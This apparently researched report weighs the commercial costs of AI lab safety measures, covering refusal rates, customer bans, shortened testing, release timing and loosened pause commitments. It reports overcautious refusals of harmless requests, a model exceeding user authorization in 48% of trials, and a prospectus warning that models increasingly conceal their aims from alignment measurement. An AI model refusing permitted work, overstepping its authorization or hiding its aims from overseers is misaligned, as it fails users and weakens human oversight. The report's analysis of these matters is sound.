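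If every refused request came from a paying customer and earned nothing, 0.05% of third-quarter revenue would be $8.5 million, and 0.38% would be $64 million. But agents may suffer more than these averages suggest, because one refusal can stop a long job. For a job of 100 requests with independent refusals, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 = 4.9%

At a refusal rate of 0.38% it would be 32%. In practice refusals cluster in subjects close to the danger rather than occurring independently, so most programmers will never see one while some chemists and biologists will see many.

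*BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen biological sequences for danger and found that refusal rates varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus, but only slightly more toxins (83% against 76%). The extra refusals added little protection, so at least some of them were avoidable. The test set had a far higher share of toxins than normal traffic, so its refusal rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary customers.

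A lab can win back some of these sales by offering a model with different safeguards to different customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, but has different safeguards and is available only through trusted programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Checking those customers costs money, but probably much less than refusing all of them.

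A safeguard's compute overhead is of little use without its refusal rate, because a safeguard that refuses nearly everything uses the least compute per request. In one setting in the tests that included ECSO, a rival design used less compute per query but refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests.

### Revenue from customers who break the rules

The largest published number that looks like a safety cost is about customers, not compute. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes, that is

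5% × $33.242 billion = $1.7 billion, and 7% × $33.242 billion = $2.3 billion

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that the estimate covers sales made before Anthropic limited or ended the customers' access, so Anthropic received that revenue. The forgone sales are those it would have made to these customers afterwards. If the same share applied to the third quarter and Anthropic lost all of it, sales would fall by $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter, more than the $600 million that price cuts and discounts took from third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has not forecast losing all of it, and some customers may return through new accounts.

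Only some of the lost business would be a safety cost. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is meant to prevent real-world harm, but its commercial terms also protect the company from competitors. For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Even a company with no interest in safety would want to stop that, though there is also a safety argument for doing so, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

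But this case accounts for little of the estimated $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Even at a dollar per exchange, 16 million exchanges would be worth $16 million, about 1% of the lower estimate, and they all took place before the end of February. The prospectus doesn't name the customers, and the estimate doesn't separate dangerous use from resold accounts, copying or use in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

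As with a delayed release, lost revenue overstates lost profit. At a 60% serving margin, losing $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in sales reduces profit by $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion. The loss may be much smaller when chips are scarce. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 80 cents for each dollar of revenue it added in the third quarter. If each dollar of lost sales saved the same 80 cents, profit would fall by only $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion, and it might not fall at all if another customer was waiting for the capacity.

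Counts of banned accounts are also a poor measure of cost. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). Many of these may have been free accounts or one person's duplicates. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000, or about one in nine of those appealed. The overturned bans were 0.4% of the total, but the true share of mistakes could be higher because most people who lose an account don't appeal.

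A forgone sale is easier to identify when the customer openly asks for something the lab won't provide. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to cut ties with Anthropic and label it a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or surveillance tools (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The department's contract was worth up to $200 million, and the label could also have driven away companies that sell to the military. Anthropic therefore knew who the customer was and what refusing might cost.

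### Does safety spending follow margins?

Nobody has a series of safety budgets to compare with the labs' margins, so any answer depends on a few episodes, and they don't fit a simple pattern. Anthropic expanded its systems for catching rule-breakers in August and September 2026, when its adjusted operating margin was falling from 19% to 15%, which is the opposite of what the thin-margin argument predicts. But dropping customers cost Anthropic unusually little while it was renting expensive short-term chips, and because it was about to sell shares, it had reason to deal with a problem it would have to disclose. Bans had also risen steeply in the first half of the year, when margins were improving, though more bans could simply mean that more people were abusing the service.

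OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team looks more like the mines in a boom, when time became too valuable to spend on safety, than like a case of thin margins. The team lacked chips, while investors were eager to fund OpenAI despite its operating margin of −237% in 2024.

A safety budget's share of revenue would be misleading even if the labs published it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so a safety budget that grew fivefold over the same year would have shrunk by more than half as a share of revenue. The share can also fall because safeguards become more efficient. The classifier overhead, for example, fell from about 24% to under 1% while the safeguards got better.

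Labs might cut safety first because few people would notice. OpenAI could turn down its safety researchers' requests for chips without losing a sale, and the public learned that it had done so only because people left and talked.

Commercial limits also shaped the design of Anthropic's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues first capped how many harmless requests their system could block, then looked for the strongest protection within those caps, and concluded that the result was practical to deploy. A year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that compute overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Engineers have to set some limit on refusals and overhead, because a model that refuses 44% of requests can't protect users who switch to a rival. But these limits were based on what customers would tolerate, and a price war could tighten them.

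Investors may not reward safety much either. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic's prospectus tries to make the company sound normal, mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. This is one critic's reading, and a prospectus is a cautious legal document. Still, a company that thought shareholders would pay extra for sacrifices for safety would not write this way. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that investors' demands for financial progress will compete with what business customers care about, including trust.

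Those business customers are the best reason to expect the opposite. About 11,900 of them, each spending at least $100,000 a year, bring in 74% of Anthropic's revenue (Sacra), and they have a lot to lose if an agent deletes files or contacts the wrong people. Suppose a programming job costs $3 in tokens, and an agent that exceeds its instructions causes $2,000 of damage. A model that lowers the chance of this from 0.2% to 0.1% saves the customer $2 per job on average, so the customer should be willing to pay up to two thirds more for it. A lab that can charge such a premium has a commercial reason to fund research that makes its agents follow instructions more reliably.

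Labs do advertise this kind of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and reports a new test of whether models go beyond what the user authorized when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Because OpenAI chose the test and published the result in an advertisement, the result is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere and better evidence that OpenAI believes buyers care about this kind of safety.

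Anthropic's most visible campaign about trust was a Super Bowl advertisement promising to keep Claude free of ads. That promise concerns the customer's experience and has little to do with dangerous misuse. No study has yet measured how much more customers pay for a safer model when the alternatives are equally able.

OpenAI built its new test after an embarrassing incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The public failure gave the company a reason to pay for a fix, which then became a selling point. A safeguard against helping someone build a weapon is unlikely to get funding this way, because the people harmed would rarely be paying customers.

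## Whether commercial pressure has speeded up releases

Labs keep their safety budgets private, but their release dates are public, and staff and outside testers sometimes disclose how much time they had to examine a model before release. Labs clearly hurried some releases and held a few others back, but it is harder to tell whether commercial pressure explains the difference.

### Testing time at OpenAI

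In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed competition. One said testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Two years later, some testers of o3 were getting less than a week.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain much of the cut in testing time, since a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. Automation helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought to look for. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

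Testing time fell by much more than the faster replacement of models might justify. GPT-4's six months of testing equalled about 43% of the 14 months that it and its updates were OpenAI's leading models, while o3's week equalled about 6% of its 16 weeks as the leading model. These testing times come from a few testers, and OpenAI's own staff may have had longer.

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is better evidence of why a lab hurried. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish in time. OpenAI launched the model the day before the conference opened. It told The Washington Post that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners. OpenAI's large losses that year might explain why it was in a hurry generally, but only Google's plans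 explain why it launched that week.

### Late safety documents

Labs usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. In 2025 several cards were late or missing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI also took about three weeks to publish a card for its deep research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI took six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. One of its advisers said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results until August.

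When the model cards came out late, people were using the models for weeks before outsiders could check the labs' work. The labs could have held the models until the cards were ready, but chose not to. The late cards don't prove that the tests were late, because writing up results takes time.

### Intervals between flagship models

| OpenAI model | Release | Days since the previous row | Anthropic model | Release | Days since the previous row |
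|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 426 (since GPT-4) | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 87 (since Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 206 | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 75 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 132 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 111 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 126 | | | |

OpenAI's release intervals shortened sharply until spring 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's shortened later. Between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, an average of at least one large model every 52 days. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1.

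Anthropic's releases became more frequent in the same months that its finances improved, contrary to the thin-margin argument. The fat-margin argument fits better, but so does the simpler explanation that development itself had sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A lab that develops models faster can release them more often without testing any of them less.

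Faster research increases the pressure to cut testing, even if no lab's margins have changed. Suppose a lab takes 90 days to develop a model and 30 to test it, so testing takes a quarter of the cycle. If development shrinks to 40 days and testing stays at 30, testing takes 43% of the cycle, and rivals that have also speeded up will release more models during those 30 days than they did before.

### Models that labs held back

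Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos looks like the most expensive on record. In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin accused the company of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had put safety first, including a four-month hold on Mythos (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) gives the dates. Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but had not finished its safeguards against cyberattacks, so it gave access to only a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences. The public got access in June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, from early June, confirms that Anthropic had not yet released Mythos widely.

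Anthropic probably gave up some of its lead by holding the model back, but the delay doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, while most customers were still waiting for the model. Anthropic was also too short of chips to serve a very large model to everyone in February, and the extra capacity it rented from SpaceX began to arrive only in May. The safety reason for the delay may be entirely sincere, but Anthropic gave up less by waiting than a lab with idle chips would have.

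OpenAI has also delayed a model to allow more safety tests. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, and OpenAI released it in August. A lab can't take back a model's parameters once it publishes them, which is a good reason for extra care. OpenAI also charged nothing for the model, so it lost no sales by waiting.

The latest delay affects training. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes the aim as improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment." No incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.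 Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from model development to safety and security work, and said the delay could last longer than six weeks.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following the largest initial public offering on record. The company therefore had plenty of financial slack, which fits the thin-margin argument. It also had less reason than usual to fear losing business, because GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had released 13 days before the announcement, disappointed many customers. Delaying pretraining is also cheaper than holding back a finished model, because chips set aside for training can serve customers in the meantime. Anthropic had been renting expensive short-term compute, so the delay may even have saved it money.

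*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of about $105 billion, far more than the estimated cost of a short delay. But investors may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

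Labs also say in their written policies how they would respond to a less careful competitor. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

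Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, says the company's decision to adopt the safeguards it describes may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. The reason it gives is that safeguards at one lab protect society much less if other labs have none.

Anthropic had made the strongest commitment to pausing. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the one commitment that bound the company. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced it with published goals that Anthropic grades itself on. *The pause Anthropic deleted* explains that Anthropic will now pause only if its leaders decide both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. Anthropic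 says it made the change because if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe."

Both critics overstate how firm the old promise was. The 2023 policy already allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. By late 2024 Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. But version 3.0 went much further by making rivals' conduct part of the ordinary test for pausing.

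If each frontier lab independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk with ten labs is 65%, and it falls to 61% if one of them pauses. With two labs, one lab's pause cuts the risk from 19% to 10%. A pause therefore helps in both cases, and helps a lot when there are few labs. To conclude that a pause would make the world less safe, Anthropic has to believe that by staying in front it reduces the danger from other labs by more than the danger it adds itself.

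In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes in a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good safety practices, partly to attract staff who care about them. He admits that the effect is stronger for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that racing for the lead makes others race too, and that a lab could set the same example from second place.

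None of these clauses mentions money, so a profitable lab can use them as easily as a poor one. The timing of Anthropic's change doesn't suggest a shortage of cash either, since the company had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. It also decided to hold back Mythos in the same month that it loosened the policy, so the weaker promise didn't immediately lead to less careful releases.

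### What Anthropic told investors

In the risk factors of its prospectus, Anthropic says that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reads this as an admission that the company's commercial aims could conflict with safety.

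Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research." Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their aims, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." A company that lets AI do more of its safety research to keep up could therefore become less able to tell whether that research is sound.

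Anthropic said in the amended filing of 2 November that it might "imminently" reach its policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted by Rijo). Eight days later it said it had reached the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models.

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any further steps to apply to the whole industry. He also concludes that its core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

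The first conclusion matches Amodei's September essay, which committed Anthropic alone to the evaluators and left limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies and governments. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal, also for a coordinated slowdown. But a month after Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic delayed its training run on its own, so the conclusion was a little too strong.

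Anthropic will still go only so far alone. Amodei wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much extra delay Anthropic thinks it can accept only if its rivals have to wait too.

Mowshowitz's second conclusion deserves more caution as evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Companies list everything that might go wrong in their risk factors because shareholders can sue over a danger they left out. A warning that Anthropic could lose without AI-assisted research is evidence that its lawyers thought this was a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that the company has decided to pursue that research whatever the risks.

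Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to speed up releases. The founders hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the board (Anthropic). Pressure from the stock market would therefore have to come indirectly, through employees who own shares or through the need to raise more money later.

### Companies that don't depend on AI profits

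Thin margins don't seem to explain why labs rushed releases, because Google and Meta were not the most careful labs despite their large profits. In 2024 Google's parent company made a net profit of about $100 billion, and Meta made about $62 billion, so both could have paid their safety staff even if a new model sold poorly.

Google and Meta do not have noticeably better records. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, as OpenAI did with deep research. Google's safety framework also has a clause about rivals. Meta's has a similar provision, which sets risk thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may not count as crossing the threshold. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new product features, which would let it release them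 faster. Meta said people would still review new and complicated cases.

Google's history is a better test because it compares the same company before and after ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA but did not offer it to the public as a product, partly because of the risk to its reputation. Within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google was planning to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to review some AI products faster, according to The New York Times. It opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023.

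Google's operating margin fell from 31% to 26% in 2022, but the company still made a profit of about $60 billion that year. The arrival of a rival explains Google's faster releases much better than a shortage of money does. Arrow's theory also predicts this, since Google had little reason to replace its profits from search until a rival threatened to do so.

This rules out the idea that labs hurry *only* when margins are thin, but thin margins could still add to the pressure. xAI, which was losing money heavily, took twice as long as Google to publish its model card. Outsiders don't know how long Google tests its models, so they can't say whether it is more careful than OpenAI in testing, which matters most.

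### Telling the causes apart

Several pressures could produce the same hurried release, but each should leave a different pattern in the dates.

| Possible cause | Timing it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | Tests shorten as reserves run down and lengthen after a lab raises money | Mixed: Anthropic delayed training after its share sale, but weakened its pause promise after a funding round |
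| Competition for customers | Tests shorten when a rival's launch is near | GPT-4o, and Google after ChatGPT |
| Fundraising | Releases come just before a funding round or share sale | Fable 5.2 came ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading |
| Competition for staff | Labs slow down after resignations or protests by staff | Anthropic's training delay followed several of these |
| National rivalry | American labs react more to Chinese releases than to equally good American ones | One statement by Altman about DeepSeek |
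| Belief that advanced AI is near | Labs hurry training and internal use, even if the public has to wait | Mythos, and the prospectus's account of AI-assisted research |

The evidence that commercial pressure has speeded up releases is strongest for competition for customers, because staff described that pressure as it happened. The need to keep staff may instead slow releases. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A lab that depends on these employees has a commercial reason to slow down, although researchers also like to work wherever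 the best models are.

National rivalry is hard to separate from ordinary competition. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but he called DeepSeek a new competitor and did not mention China. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, so he could consistently accept a delay of a few weeks.

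A lab that mainly wanted to reach advanced AI first would care little about release dates, because it could use its best model for its own research before releasing it, as Anthropic could have done with Mythos. Holding back a release is therefore weak evidence that a lab isn't racing. A delay in training the next model is better evidence, because it slows the lab's own research too.

Release dates alone can also mislead, because frontier labs now release models so often that close launches are bound to happen by chance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days after Fable 5.2. If a lab releases a flagship every 70 days without regard to its rivals, the chance that one falls within eight days of a particular rival launch, before or after, is

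17 / 70 = 24%

With three such labs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. Even launches on the same day show only that labs time their announcements, since a lab may have finished testing weeks earlier and kept the model ready.

To test these explanations, researchers would need to know when each lab finished training a model, when testers received it, when they reported their results, and when the lab had planned to release it. If a lab planned four weeks of testing and cut it to two on the day a rival announced a launch, the cause would be fairly clear. If the cuts came when cash was low and no rival launch was near, that would be the first direct evidence for the thin-margin argument. Labs don't publish these dates, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could record them.
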